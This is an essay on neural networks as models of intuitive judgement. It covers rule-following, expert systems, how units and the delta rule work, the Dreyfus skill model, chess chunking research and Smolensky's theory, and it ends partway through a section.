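# Neural Networks as Models of Intuitive Judgement

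## Intuition, rules and neural networks

Connectionism is the programme of explaining thought by networks of simple units joined by weighted connections. It began in the 1940s, but its boldest claims date from the 1980s, when a group of psychologists and computer scientists proposed that such networks produce intuitive judgements, such as a chess master's sense of the right move or a speaker's sense of the right word form. People make intuitive judgements without consciously applying rules, as when they recognise at a glance who has just walked into the room. Long multiplication is not intuitive in this sense, because the person works through the steps and could recite them.

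The chemist and philosopher Polanyi (1962) pointed out in *Tacit Knowing* that any description we can give of a friend fits millions of other people, yet we can pick the friend out from all of them. The British police of his day tried to solve this problem by having witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, but the result served only as one clue among others. When investigators showed the spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated. He recognised the man only from a film of him walking about, using cues he could not have listed.

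Grammar is another everyday example. A native speaker hears at once that "She told me the problem" is fine and "She explained me the problem" is not, but usually can't say what is wrong with the second sentence. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland contrasted this kind of knowledge with "i before e except after c", a rule that people can state and use to check a spelling. Many linguists concluded that speakers must know the rules of grammar in some other way, but it is hard to say what that way might be.

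### What it is to follow a rule

A cook who works from a recipe is a clear example of someone following rules. The instructions are written down or memorized, the cook consults them, and different instructions would have led to a different dish.

An instruction might also guide a person without their knowledge. Rumelhart and McClelland describe a view on which the mind stores the rules of grammar as propositions, but keeps them in a closed-off subsystem or in a code that only the language system can read. On this view, speakers constantly apply the rules but cannot state them.

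A planet follows a rule only in the sense that an equation describes its orbit; it does not store or solve the equation. Similarly, the regular pattern of a honeycomb, an example that Rumelhart and McClelland borrow, comes from balls of wax pressing on one another, and no part of the process contains a statement of the pattern. Computers have regularities of this sort too. In *Does the Eye Know Calculus?*, the philosopher de Sousa (1991) repeats Douglas Hofstadter's example of an operating system that bogs down once about 35 people are using it. The programmer cannot fix this by changing 35 to 60, because the number is not written anywhere in the program.

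An explicit rule, then, is an instruction that a system stores as such and consults when applying it. The recipe is an explicit rule, and so is the hidden grammar, if it exists, but the equation of the orbit is not. A hidden grammar and a mere regularity look the same from outside, because both yield orderly behaviour and leave the speaker with nothing to report. Asking people how they do it will therefore not show whether they are following a hidden grammar.

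Not every rule can be explicit, either. De Sousa recalls Lewis Carroll's fable in which Achilles offers a tortoise the premises "p" and "if p then q". The tortoise accepts both but will not conclude q until Achilles adds the premise that if p, and if p then q, then q. Achilles adds it, and the tortoise asks for another premise to justify that step, and so on without end. A system that follows rules must therefore have some parts that work without instructions. Even firm believers in stored rules need such parts, so the disagreement is over how much of thinking these parts do.

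### The bicycle

Riding a bicycle is the standard test case, partly because physics supplies a rule for it. Take a rider leaning at a steady angle θ while moving at speed v around a curve of radius r. The lean balances the turn when tan θ = v²/(gr), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For small angles this gives

r ≈ v² / (gθ)

so a rider at 5 metres per second who tips by 0.1 radians (about six degrees) needs a curve of roughly 25 metres, and at twice the speed needs one of roughly 100. Polanyi published a version of this rule, and thought that cyclists observe it without being able to state it. No cyclist consults it as a cook consults a recipe. Learners who memorise it still fall off.

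So either riders apply the rule unconsciously, or it merely describes what they do. In *The Skill of Bicycle Riding*, Doyle (1987) measured how riders keep their balance. He built a bicycle without the gyroscopic and castor effects that help an ordinary one stay upright, so that every correction had to come from the rider. He then blindfolded his subjects and recorded roll and steering as they rode slowly in a straight line. The movement of the handlebars copied, after a delay, the rate at which the bicycle was tipping, and riders added brief pushes that controlled the angle of lean. A simulation that combined these two elements behaved almost exactly like the real riders.

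In *Tacit knowledge*, the management scholar Gourlay (2005) concludes from Doyle's work that Polanyi was wrong about what cyclists do, and that there may be no need to credit them with unspoken rules at all. Gourlay also cites Doyle's observation that wet tyre tracks show the front wheel turning briefly away from a bend before turning into it, which most riders would deny doing. The criticism of Polanyi seems fair, though Doyle's main recordings cover slow, straight riding and hardly touch the steady curves to which the formula applies. The claim about unspoken rules goes further than the measurements support. Doyle found a better description of the riding, but we cannot tell from that alone whether the nervous system stores it.

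*It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* (Cook, 2004) describes a controller that rides a simulated bicycle with only two artificial neurons. An earlier program that learned by trial and reward still could not ride in a straight line after 1,700 practice rides. According to the local news site Pasadena Now, Cook found a simple weighted sum of the controller's inputs "surprisingly competent". He chose the constants himself, so the controller is not a model of learning, but it rides without looking up any instructions about riding.

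### The rule-based programme

From the late 1960s to the 1980s, the leading theory of the mind was what Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2002), in *Connectionism and the Mind*, call the symbolic paradigm. On this theory, thinking consists of manipulating symbols, which are lasting items that stand for things. The mind stores symbols in memory, retrieves them and transforms them according to rules, as a digital computer does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives a simple example. A program receives the sentence "Fred likes broccoli and Sam likes cauliflower", applies a rule for sentences of the form "p and q", and outputs "Fred likes broccoli". The rule depends on the sentence's form, so it would work equally well for any other pair of facts.

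Expert systems put this theory to commercial and medical use. An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as a long list of if-then rules. MYCIN, written at Stanford University in the 1970s, had several hundred rules for diagnosing bacterial infections. One was roughly that if the organism stains gram-positive, is round and grows in chains, it is probably a streptococcus. The program applied such rules one after another until it reached a diagnosis, and it could print the rules it had used, which made its reasoning easy to inspect.

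The hard part of building an expert system was getting the rules, which someone had to do by interviewing a specialist. The specialist would offer a rule, then meet a case that the rule got wrong and add an exception, which often needed exceptions of its own. Builders of these systems came to call this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Everyday concepts cause the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the example of defining a tiger as a large black and orange feline, which wrongly excludes albino tigers.

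Polanyi had already offered a reason why experts struggle to explain their methods. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but a student can't use the list until he has learned to apply it at the bedside, and a taxonomist needs years of practice before he can place a new insect among the 800,000 known species. Such people focus on the disease or the species and rely on the details without attending to them. If they turn their attention to the details, their skill suffers, much as a batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball. An interviewer who asks experts about their method makes them shift their attention in this way.

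The bottleneck in getting rules from specialists was a serious practical problem for expert systems, but it was weaker evidence that the specialists used no rules. De Sousa leans towards the view that they used none. He observes that nobody has managed to write down the principles behind much of how we weigh evidence, and that one explanation is that we don't use any. Defenders of the symbolic theory could reply that the right rules exist and researchers have not yet found them, since rules in a closed-off subsystem would be just as hard to elicit in an interview as rules that do not exist. To make the case against hidden rules, someone had to show a mechanism that could make the same judgements without them.

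### How a network computes

McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton begin *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* by observing that people are neither quicker nor more precise than machines, but are far better at recognizing objects in a natural scene and understanding language. The connectionists thought this difference came from the kind of computing involved, whereas the classic explanation was that machines lacked the right software.

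The basic element of their models is the unit, a very simple computing device whose current numerical value is its activation. Units pass their activation to one another along connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that gives its strength. A positive weight makes the receiving unit more likely to become active and a negative weight makes it less likely. To find a unit's new value, multiply the activation of each unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, and add up the results:

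net input = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

The simplest kind of unit then switches on (activation 1) if the sum exceeds a threshold and stays off (activation 0) otherwise. In other kinds, the activation varies smoothly with the sum.

Suppose that one unit is meant to recognise Anna, and switches on when its net input exceeds 0.5. It has three inputs, each of which is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The weights are 0.6 for curly hair, 0.3 for glasses and −0.1 for a hat, since Anna seldom wears one. When Anna arrives with curly hair, glasses and a hat, the sum is 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the unit correctly switches on. A stranger then arrives with curly hair but no glasses or hat. The sum is 0.6, so the unit wrongly switches on again.

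Learning consists in correcting the weights after such an error. A common method, the delta rule, changes each weight by

learning rate × (desired activation − actual activation) × activation of the input

With a learning rate of 0.2, the weight for curly hair changes by 0.2 × (0 − 1) × 1 = −0.2 and drops to 0.4. The other two inputs were 0 when the stranger appeared, so their weights stay put. Now try both faces again:

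| Face | Net input before | Unit | Net input after | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, with hat | 0.8 | on | 0.6 | on |
| Curly-haired stranger | 0.6 | on | 0.4 | off |

One number has changed, and the unit now gets both faces right. It switches on for anyone with both curly hair and glasses, and for nobody else. That rule describes its behaviour perfectly, but nobody wrote the rule, and the unit contains only three weights and a threshold. The rule describes what the unit does, just as the equation describes how the planet moves.

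The delta rule is more capable than this example may suggest. Frank Rosenblatt, who built networks of this type in the 1950s, proved that if any set of weights can handle all the training examples, his version of the procedure will find such a set in a finite number of steps. But in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that no such set exists for some quite simple tasks. Suppose a unit with two inputs should switch on only when exactly one of them is active. Each weight must exceed the threshold, since either input alone has to be enough. The threshold cannot be negative, or the unit would switch on with no input at all. The two weights together must then also exceed the threshold, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are active.

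An extra unit between input and output solves the problem. This unit receives both inputs with weights of 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both are active. It connects to the output with a weight of −2. The two inputs also connect directly to the output with weights of 1, and the output has a threshold of 0.5. A single active input therefore gives a sum of 1 and switches the output on, while two give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and leave it off. The extra unit is called a hidden unit because it neither receives input from outside nor delivers the final answer.

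For years nobody had a good way to train networks with hidden units, because training examples specify the correct output but not what the hidden units should do. In 1986 Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published backpropagation, the method that revived the field. It calculates how much each hidden unit contributed to the total error at the output, adjusts the weights leading into that unit accordingly, and then repeats the calculation for the layer before.

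A model of reading that Rumelhart and McClelland had published a few years earlier shows how a network without rules can help explain behaviour that seems to depend on them. People identify letters more accurately in strings that obey English spelling, such as SLET, than in random strings, which suggests that they use stored spelling rules. The model had only units for letters and units for whole words, with connections between them, but it showed the same advantage. It also showed the full advantage for SLNT, which breaks the rules because it has no vowel. SLNT shares three letters with SLIT and SLOT, and the units for those words increase the activation of the units for their letters. Human readers also do as well on SLNT, although they ought to do worse if they consult spelling rules. Interviews cannot provide this sort of evidence. However, the finding concerns a small part of perception,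 and Rumelhart and McClelland granted that rules describe grammatical judgement more closely than they describe this.

### Distributed representation

The reading model gave every word its own unit. A brain organised like that would have a "grandmother neuron", which fires only when you think of your grandmother. Most connectionists preferred distributed representation, in which a concept is a pattern of activation over many units and each unit takes part in many such patterns. Ten on-off units can represent ten things if each thing has its own unit, but they can form 1,024 different patterns.

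Networks with hidden units tend to learn representations that are spread across many units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce written English. Researchers found that it represented vowels and consonants with two characteristic patterns, each spread across all the hidden units, rather than with a dedicated vowel unit or consonant unit.

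This arrangement can give similar things similar patterns, so what the network learns about one partly carries over to the other, and the network will usually still recognise an odd-looking donkey as a donkey. Damage to a few units slightly blurs many concepts but erases none. But the arrangement makes it harder to tell how the network reached its answer, because no single unit stands for a consideration that one could name.

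Today's deep networks are networks of this kind with many layers of hidden units. Researchers still train them by backpropagation, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the backbone of current connectionist research. A large language model is a deep network that learns to predict text. Training makes the same sort of small corrections to its weights whenever it predicts the next word incorrectly.

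## Expert intuition

The unit that recognises Anna makes orderly judgements without storing a rule, but this does not show that human experts work the same way. The best-known argument that they do comes from the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an applied mathematician at Berkeley. Their argument starts from how people learn a skill, especially what happens to the rules that teachers give beginners.

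### From novice to expert

*The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Stuart Dreyfus, 2004) divides skill learning into five stages and uses chess as one of its main examples. A novice learns a point value for each piece and the rule that you should exchange pieces whenever you capture more value than you lose. Anyone can apply this rule without a feel for the game, but it makes the novice easy to beat because an opponent can give up a valuable piece as bait. An advanced beginner has seen enough positions to recognise a weakened king's side, which nobody can define precisely, and can follow the advice to attack one.

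At the next stage, competence, players notice more than they can handle and cope by choosing a plan. A player who decides to attack the king will ignore the weaknesses this creates in their own position and accept the loss of pieces the attack does not need. Because the plan may be wrong and the player alone is responsible for it, they feel elated when it succeeds and upset when they make mistakes. Dreyfus thinks nobody gets past competence without this emotional involvement. He cites Patricia Benner's research on student nurses, in which those who stayed detached stopped improving.

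Proficient players, whom Dreyfus equates with chess masters, no longer have to choose a plan. They see at once that they should attack, for example, but must still calculate how. Experts also see immediately which move to make.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, see no reason to think that the beginner's rules, or any others, play a part in expert performance. They reject the view that the expert still uses the beginner's rules automatically. Experts can recall the old rules and act on them, but then they perform as haltingly as they did when they were learning.

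The brothers tested the idea informally on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. Kaplan played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. He more than held his own over a series of games. Stuart Dreyfus compares this to a politician who can greet familiar faces in a receiving line while doing sums.

The psychologists Gobet and Chassy, in *Expertise and Intuition*, complain that the brothers' account gives too little detail to judge the result. The account omits the difference in strength between the two players and whether Kaplan played worse than usual. In a larger controlled study from 1995, Robbins and colleagues found that players chose substantially worse moves when a second task occupied the part of working memory that directs attention and planning. That study used tactical positions, where calculation matters most,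 so its result and Kaplan's may both be right.

Other evidence does show that fast judgement accounts for a lot of chess skill. Gobet and Chassy report an experiment in which a grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of chess problems within ten seconds, while a weak club player solved fewer than 5%. They also cite a finding that speed chess results share 81% of their variance with ordinary ratings. But this evidence doesn't show what produces the judgement, because a player who applied hidden rules very quickly would perform the same way.

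### Four explanations of expertise

The 1992 paper compares four explanations and tries to eliminate all but one. The traditional view in artificial intelligence was that experts reason from a theory of their subject just as beginners do, only unconsciously. The brothers admit that nobody can disprove this, but they find it implausible because experts respond so quickly and easily, and because neural networks could already behave with some intelligence without applying a theory. They add that even the most complicated expert systems had not reached true expert level in fields with measurable results.

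This last reason has become less convincing. Gobet and Chassy point out that programs that search through possible moves and replies later beat the world champions at chess and Othello. Grandmasters were also less reliable than their reputation suggested. In the ending of king and queen against king and rook, which textbooks treat as elementary, world-class players took on average four times longer to win than they needed to. These results refute the claim that expert-level play requires intuition, but they do not show that human experts search as the programs do, since no human could examine so many positions.

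Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had by then moved to the view that experts remember tens of thousands of past situations and let the most similar ones guide them. Dreyfus and Dreyfus object that such a theory has to specify how the mind measures similarity and what happens when two similar cases point to different moves. Experts cannot supply the answers, because they are not aware of consulting any cases. The brothers also argue that neural networks, and apparently brains, do not store experiences separately.

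The third explanation is that expertise is simply the result of trial and error changing the connections in the brain. Connectionist networks learned in much this way. Despite this similarity, the brothers thought that learning from examples alone would leave too much to chance and could not explain why experts who have seen quite different cases tend to agree.

Their own explanation adds a period of instruction, in which students in the same field learn similar concepts and rules, so their brains start out with similar connections. Experience then modifies those connections until they no longer correspond to any theory that could be written down. This is close to Smolensky's view that intuition cannot be completely described in concepts. The early lessons still influence the connections, which is why the experts end up agreeing. On this account, a rule can help produce an expert's skill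 even though the expert never consults it, consciously or unconsciously.

The proposal is coherent, but the argument for it is fairly weak. Arguing by elimination works only if the list of candidates is complete and the objections to the rejected ones are sound. Agreement among experts has a simpler explanation in a game like chess, where the same mistakes hurt every player, whatever they were taught. The brothers also concede that nobody knew how neurons support a beginner's conceptual thinking, so nobody could build the network their theory required.

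### Why a network might generalise wrongly

The unit that recognises Anna illustrates their worry about learning from examples alone. Its corrected weights were 0.4 for curly hair, 0.3 for glasses and −0.1 for a hat, with a threshold of 0.5. Suppose a second unit started from different weights and ended up with 0.1, 0.6 and −0.1.

| Face | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, with curly hair, glasses and hat | 0.6, on | 0.6, on |
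| Stranger with curly hair only | 0.4, off | 0.1, off |
| Stranger with glasses only | 0.3, off | 0.6, on |

Both units get both training examples right but disagree about the next person to walk in. Nothing in the training favours one over the other. Dreyfus and Dreyfus pointed out that a large network has so many weights that even tens of thousands of examples do not determine them all. They suspected that the success stories of the time came from researchers who trained many networks and published the one that did best on the test cases.

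More examples would narrow the choice, but it is also hard to say which generalisation is right. Someone asked to continue the sequence 1, 2, 4 may say 8, because each number doubles, or 7, because the gaps grow by one. Hubert Dreyfus observes in *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition* that everything resembles everything else in indefinitely many ways. When a network gives an unexpected answer, we could say that it failed to generalise, or that it had been grouping things differently from us all along.

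People mostly agree about what resembles what, and Dreyfus credits this to the body. Human brains share an innate structure that groups some inputs together. Our bodies determine what we meet early and often, such as things within reach. We also share a sense of whether we are getting a better grip on a situation, which lets us learn without a stated goal. This list seems sensible, but it leaves open how much of the human sense of similarity a network without a body could learn from enough human data.

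The brothers illustrate the danger with a story they call a legend. In the story, the army trained a network to spot tanks hidden among trees, and it succeeded even on photographs not used in training. It then failed completely on a new set. Someone noticed that all the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect the weather. Hubert Dreyfus retold the story without the word "legend" in a book published the same year.

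The tank incident probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions from several decades, which differ on the date, the country, the camera and whether the tanks appeared in sun or under cloud. None of them leads back to an original report. The most likely source is a question from the audience at a talk in the early 1960s. *Machine learning and unintended consequences* reproduces an email from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalls hearing a speaker describe a network that could detect tanks and suggesting that it had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He does not claim that anyone checked. Researchers did work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs for the US Army at about that time, but their image processing removed overall brightness, and they reported no such failure.

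There is better evidence for the worry. The same history of the legend describes a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, who trained programs to recognise objects in one collection of photographs and tested them on another. In one such comparison, accuracy for cars fell from 57% to 36%. (These programs were not neural networks, but they learned from labelled examples in the same way.) So learning from examples can depend heavily on accidents of the collection. Still, the programs kept some of their accuracy, whereas the brothers' talk of arbitrary generalisation would lead one to expect them to lose all of it.

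### Intuition as recognition

Experiments supported Simon's alternative. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that chess masters consider no more moves than weaker players do, but choose better ones. He also found that masters could look at a position for five seconds and then rebuild it almost perfectly. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated this test to find out what the masters were remembering.

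The experiment compared a master, a strong amateur (Class A in the American ratings) and a beginner. Each player looked at a chess position for five seconds and then set up the pieces from memory on an empty board. The middle-game positions held 24 to 26 pieces. In a follow-up, the players saw nine positions from a book of chess puzzles.

| | Master | Class A | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces placed correctly, middle game | about 16 | about 8 | about 4 |
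| Percentage correct, puzzle positions | 81 | 49 | 33 |
| Average pieces per chunk | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Average chunks per middle-game position | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

When the experimenters scattered the same pieces at random, the master's advantage vanished, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master therefore remembered real positions better because they contained arrangements he already knew, not because he had a better memory in general.

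The last two rows of the table concern these familiar arrangements, which Chase and Simon call chunks. To find where one chunk ended and the next began, they had the players copy a position that stayed in view. When players placed several pieces after a single glance at the position, they seldom paused for more than two seconds between pieces. Chase and Simon therefore treated a pause of two seconds or more in the memory task as the start of a new chunk. Over three quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three stereotyped kinds: chains of pawns, castled kings, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

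They assumed that everyone can hold about the same small number of chunks in mind, so a master should have larger chunks but not more of them. Contrary to this prediction, the master had more chunks as well as larger ones. Because the study had only one player at each of three levels, it is also hard to know how much of the pattern was due to skill and how much to individual differences, though the main result agreed closely with de Groot's.

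To explain intuition, Simon had to account for how players find moves as well as how they remember positions. He proposed that players learn to associate each familiar pattern with actions that have worked before. For example, a player learns to consider sacrificing a bishop when the pawns near the king are arranged in a certain way. Recognising the pattern then brings the move to mind, so the player doesn't need to repeat the reasoning that first led to it.

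Such a pairing of a chunk with a move looks like a very specific if-then rule. Simon agreed with the Dreyfuses that expert intuition is fast, perceptual and the product of long practice, but he thought it could be broken down into these stored pairings. The Dreyfuses thought that an expert responds to the position as a whole. They objected that an ordinary position contains several chunks, each of which may suggest its own move, and that Simon had not explained how the player chooses among these moves.

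### Templates

Later experiments exposed a different weakness in Simon's theory. In *Templates in Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon (1996) showed players up to five positions in a row, for five seconds each. Strong players recalled more pieces than they could have held in a handful of small chunks. *Expert Chess Memory* repeated Chase and Simon's tasks and confirmed the two-second boundary, but its masters used substantially larger chunks than the master Chase and Simon tested in 1973.

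Gobet and Simon proposed the template, a large chunk with a fixed core and some open slots. The core might be the arrangement of pieces that a common opening produces, and the slots would hold the few pieces whose positions vary from game to game. A player who recognises the core needs only to fill in the slots. In the computer model CHREST, learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds, but filling a slot takes a quarter of a second. This would explain how masters take in a whole board so quickly. CHREST finds its chunks through a sequence of tests, unlike connectionist networks, which use weighted connections.

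Gobet and Chassy argue that this theory captures the wholeness that impressed the Dreyfuses, but builds it from local parts. Their best evidence comes from boards with randomly placed pieces. Chase and Simon's three players showed no advantage of skill on these boards, but larger studies found a small but reliable one. CHREST produces the same advantage because the more patterns it knows, the more often one of them appears by chance. This advantage is hard to explain if experts respond only to whole positions, since a random board as a whole resembles nothing they have seen.

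The theory accounts less well for how players choose moves. CHUMP, a variant of CHREST, associates patterns with moves from master games. When the patterns it recognises are linked to different moves, it counts how many are linked to each move and how often each pairing occurred in training. In principle, this answers the objection about choosing between chunks. But CHUMP played poorly, especially in tactical positions. Gobet and Chassy conclude that human players alternate between recognition and search. In their account, a familiar pattern brings a move to mind, the player imagines its consequences, and the imagined position brings further patterns to mind.

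*Against a "Mindless" Account of Perceptual Expertise* raises a different objection to Hubert Dreyfus, who held that experts perform best without drawing on concepts, attention or memory. A radiologist is more likely to notice a subtle fracture of the pelvis after learning that the patient is a gymnast or a hurdler, because these athletes often have such fractures. Dreyfus could answer that the radiologist's background knowledge has become part of a trained network and no longer involves thought. The paper responds by citing an experiment by Harel, Kravitz and Baker. They showed people the same picture, such as one of a cow, and asked either whether the object was natural or man-made, or which way the image was tilted. Activity in the higher visual areas of the brain changed with the question, so what people intend to do affects how they see.

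The experiment shows that attention can shape perception, but answering questions about a cow is not much like playing a five-second game of chess. The radiologist example is a stronger objection, because a fact that anyone can state changes what an expert sees. But that fact is not a rule for reading X-rays, so one can accept that experts use concepts and still doubt that they apply stored rules.

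### Chess networks without search

CHUMP's weak play suggested that recognition alone is not enough to play well. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, a 2024 paper by Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a harder test of this idea with a much larger network. The researchers took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish, a powerful conventional chess program, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which gave them about 15 billion examples. They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's estimates. To play, the program uses the network to score every legal move in the current position and picks the one with the highest score, without working through replies and counter-replies.

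Against human players on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz, a fast form of chess, which put it among the strongest players on the site. Against other programs, its rating was only about 2300. Some of its failures came from the way it worked. It received only the current position, not the game's history, so it could not detect when a move would allow a draw by repetition. In overwhelmingly winning positions, many moves scored almost equally well, and it sometimes switched between them without delivering checkmate.

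This result is awkward for both the Dreyfuses and their critics. The brothers had allowed that networks might master chess, but they expected a network to need something like a beginner's concepts first, and this one learned only from examples. Chess games soon reach positions that nobody has played before, so it must have generalised usefully from those examples. The result also shows, against the critics, that strong play does not require a separate search procedure when choosing a move. But the training did depend on search, because the network learned from the evaluations of a program that looks many moves ahead, without being shown the calculations behind them.

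The network might still do something like search internally, even though the program has no search procedure. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues looked for this in a different network, the one that proposes moves for the chess program Leela Chess Zero, and ran it without Leela's usual search. This network keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could interfere with one square at a time. They gave it puzzles in which the right move depends on a particular follow-up after the opponent's reply. They then replaced the activations for one square with those from a slightly altered position that had a different right move.

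Interfering with most squares made little difference, but interfering with the square where the player's follow-up move would land often sharply reduced the network's preference for the right first move. The network was therefore using information about a move two turns ahead. The researchers also trained a simple read-out to predict the follow-up move from the activations alone, and it was right 92% of the time.

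They had chosen positions that reward looking ahead and in which the network found a single best line. Their results do not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play, or that it compares many lines as a search program would. In *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025), Cruz extended the analysis and found signs that the network holds information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about alternative lines. The effect varied greatly between positions. We cannot assume that the DeepMind network works the same way, although the success of its training is a reason to investigate. Other researchers have extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a network that learned by playing against itself.

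From the outside, Leela's network looks like the Dreyfuses' expert because it turns a position into a move in a single pass, with no visible intermediate steps. In some positions, however, that pass includes the kind of calculation a beginner makes laboriously: if I go here and she goes there, then I can go there. The Dreyfuses treated the speed and ease of experts as evidence against unconscious reasoning. That evidence is weaker than they supposed, because the network's fast response can include some look-ahead without any visible steps.

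We can still call a grandmaster's snap judgement intuitive if we mean only that she did not reach it by consciously applying rules. The word then describes what she is aware of, and her brain may be matching patterns, looking ahead or doing both. Jenner and colleagues found activations that carry information about future moves, but they did not find a stored instruction to look ahead that the network follows, so their result does not show that the network relies on hidden rules.

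## Smolensky's theory of intuition

Dreyfus and Dreyfus held that an expert's connections end up matching no theory that anyone could write down. A few years earlier, Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist at the University of Colorado who had trained as a physicist, had worked out a more exact version of this idea. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) set out numbered hypotheses about what produces intuitive judgements and the level at which an exact description of it is possible. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the article with replies from psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists.

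Smolensky calls whatever produces skilled, unreflective behaviour the intuitive processor. It handles perception, practised movement, fluent speech and an expert's hunches, while a conscious rule interpreter follows verbal instructions step by step. He thinks rules are the right form for knowledge that many people must share, because strangers must be able to read a law or a theorem, check how someone applied it, and use it themselves without years of practice. Knowledge one person gains from experience does not have to meet those demands, so it may take a quite different form.

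### Unconscious rules

Smolensky rejects the familiar hypothesis that intuition works like conscious rule-following, except that it is unconscious. According to this hypothesis, the intuitive processor runs language-like rules one after another (hypothesis 4a), and the symbols in those rules stand for much the same concepts that people consciously use when they think about the subject (4b).

A student learning about electric circuits writes down Ohm's law, voltage equals current times resistance, and works out the answer line by line. An experienced engineer looks at the same circuit and sees the answer. According to the rejected hypothesis, the engineer still applies rules about voltage, current and resistance, and practice has only made the process faster and unconscious. Some computer models of the time worked this way, representing the expert's knowledge as a condensed version of the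 novice's rules.

Smolensky gives three reasons why connectionists had lost faith in this hypothesis. Programs built on it were too brittle and inflexible to pass for human experts. Putting expert knowledge into rules seemed impractical in many areas, including common sense. And the hypothesis had contributed almost nothing to understanding how the brain represents knowledge.

These complaints about the results of a research programme don't refute it, and Smolensky doesn't claim that they do. The first two can be answered in the same way as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, by saying that nobody had yet found the right rules. The third carries little weight, because a theory of what program the mind runs need not explain how brain tissue runs it. Smolensky says that he is formulating the connectionist position, not arguing that it is true, and he calls the motive for pursuing it a hunch.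 But he points out that the people who had the hunch knew the symbolic approach well. Three of the five speakers advertised for a 1986 connectionist symposium in Geneva had been major contributors to that approach for many years.

### Concepts as patterns

Smolensky replaces the rejected hypothesis with a different process, a different account of meaning, and a claim about where an exact description of intuition can be found.

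| | Rejected view | Smolensky's view |
|---|---|---|
| How intuition works | Stored rules apply one after another (4a) | Many activations change together, as numerical equations dictate (8a) |
| What the basic elements mean | Each symbol stands for an everyday concept (4b) | A concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns (8b) |
| Where the exact description lies | In terms of everyday concepts | Only in terms of the units (8c) |

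The state of the intuitive processor at any moment is a list of numbers, one for each unit's activation. An equation determines how these numbers change over time, much as the laws of motion determine how the planets move. In one large class of models, each unit computes its new activation from its weighted inputs, as the unit that recognised Anna did. The weights contain all the system's knowledge, and they change during learning according to a second equation.

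A neural network would be too weak if its single units stood for everyday concepts. Activation could spread from "doctor" to "nurse", which might explain why people name some words faster than others, but the network could not answer questions or judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Symbolic programs get their power from complicated operations on symbols with simple meanings. A network can perform only simple operations, so Smolensky concludes that the complexity must lie in what its units represent.

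Smolensky borrows an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, who defended symbolic theories of the mind. A network might represent a cup of coffee by activating units for features such as an upright container with a handle, a hot liquid, a burnt smell, and a brown liquid touching porcelain. Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup leaves a pattern for coffee that still includes the brown liquid touching porcelain. Subtracting an empty can from a can of coffee would leave a different pattern. The network therefore has no single pattern for coffee, only a family of overlapping patterns that vary with the context. Because they overlap, the network can treat coffee in much the same way wherever it appears.

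In a commentary on the article, Dreyfus and Dreyfus welcomed this dependence on context. They had feared at first that Smolensky was just replacing everyday symbols with smaller ones whose meanings stayed the same in every context.

Smolensky distinguishes the conceptual level, at which we talk of coffee and cups, from the subconceptual level, at which we talk of units and their activations. He places the subconceptual level above the level of neurons. Neurons have positions in the brain, send discrete pulses over long distances and use many kinds of signal, whereas units have no location and exchange only one kind of signal. Smolensky lists these differences himself, and hopes only that the best network models will one day prove to be reasonable approximations of what neurons do.

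Smolensky's boldest hypothesis is that complete, formal and precise descriptions of intuition are generally "tractable" only at the subconceptual level (8c). A description in everyday concepts must be limited in some way, such as covering only part of the process, being merely qualitative, or holding only roughly or under ideal conditions. Smolensky compares the two levels to classical and quantum mechanics. Newton's laws predict the flight of a ball very well, but the exact laws are those of quantum mechanics, which describe particles and also explain where Newton's laws fail.

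Dietrich and Fields (1988), in *Some assumptions underlying Smolensky's treatment of connectionism*, object that Smolensky treats a practical difficulty as one of principle. Given exact equations for the units and a fixed list of which patterns mean what, a patient researcher could calculate what happens at the conceptual level as precisely as she liked. She could, but only by calculating what every unit does and then translating the result. According to hypothesis 8c, there are no exact laws, stated only in terms of concepts, that would let her skip this work. Smolensky's reason is that the interactions between large patterns are usually too complicated to work out except approximately. This makes 8c a plausible conjecture about most networks, but it does not prove that any particular network lacks such laws.

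### Why networks are more than hardware

Someone who believes that the mind follows stored rules could also accept neural networks as an account of the brain. An engineer could build a network whose units carried out the steps of a rule-based program exactly. The network would then be the hardware that runs the mind's program, much as transistors are the hardware that runs a spreadsheet, and psychologists could ignore it.

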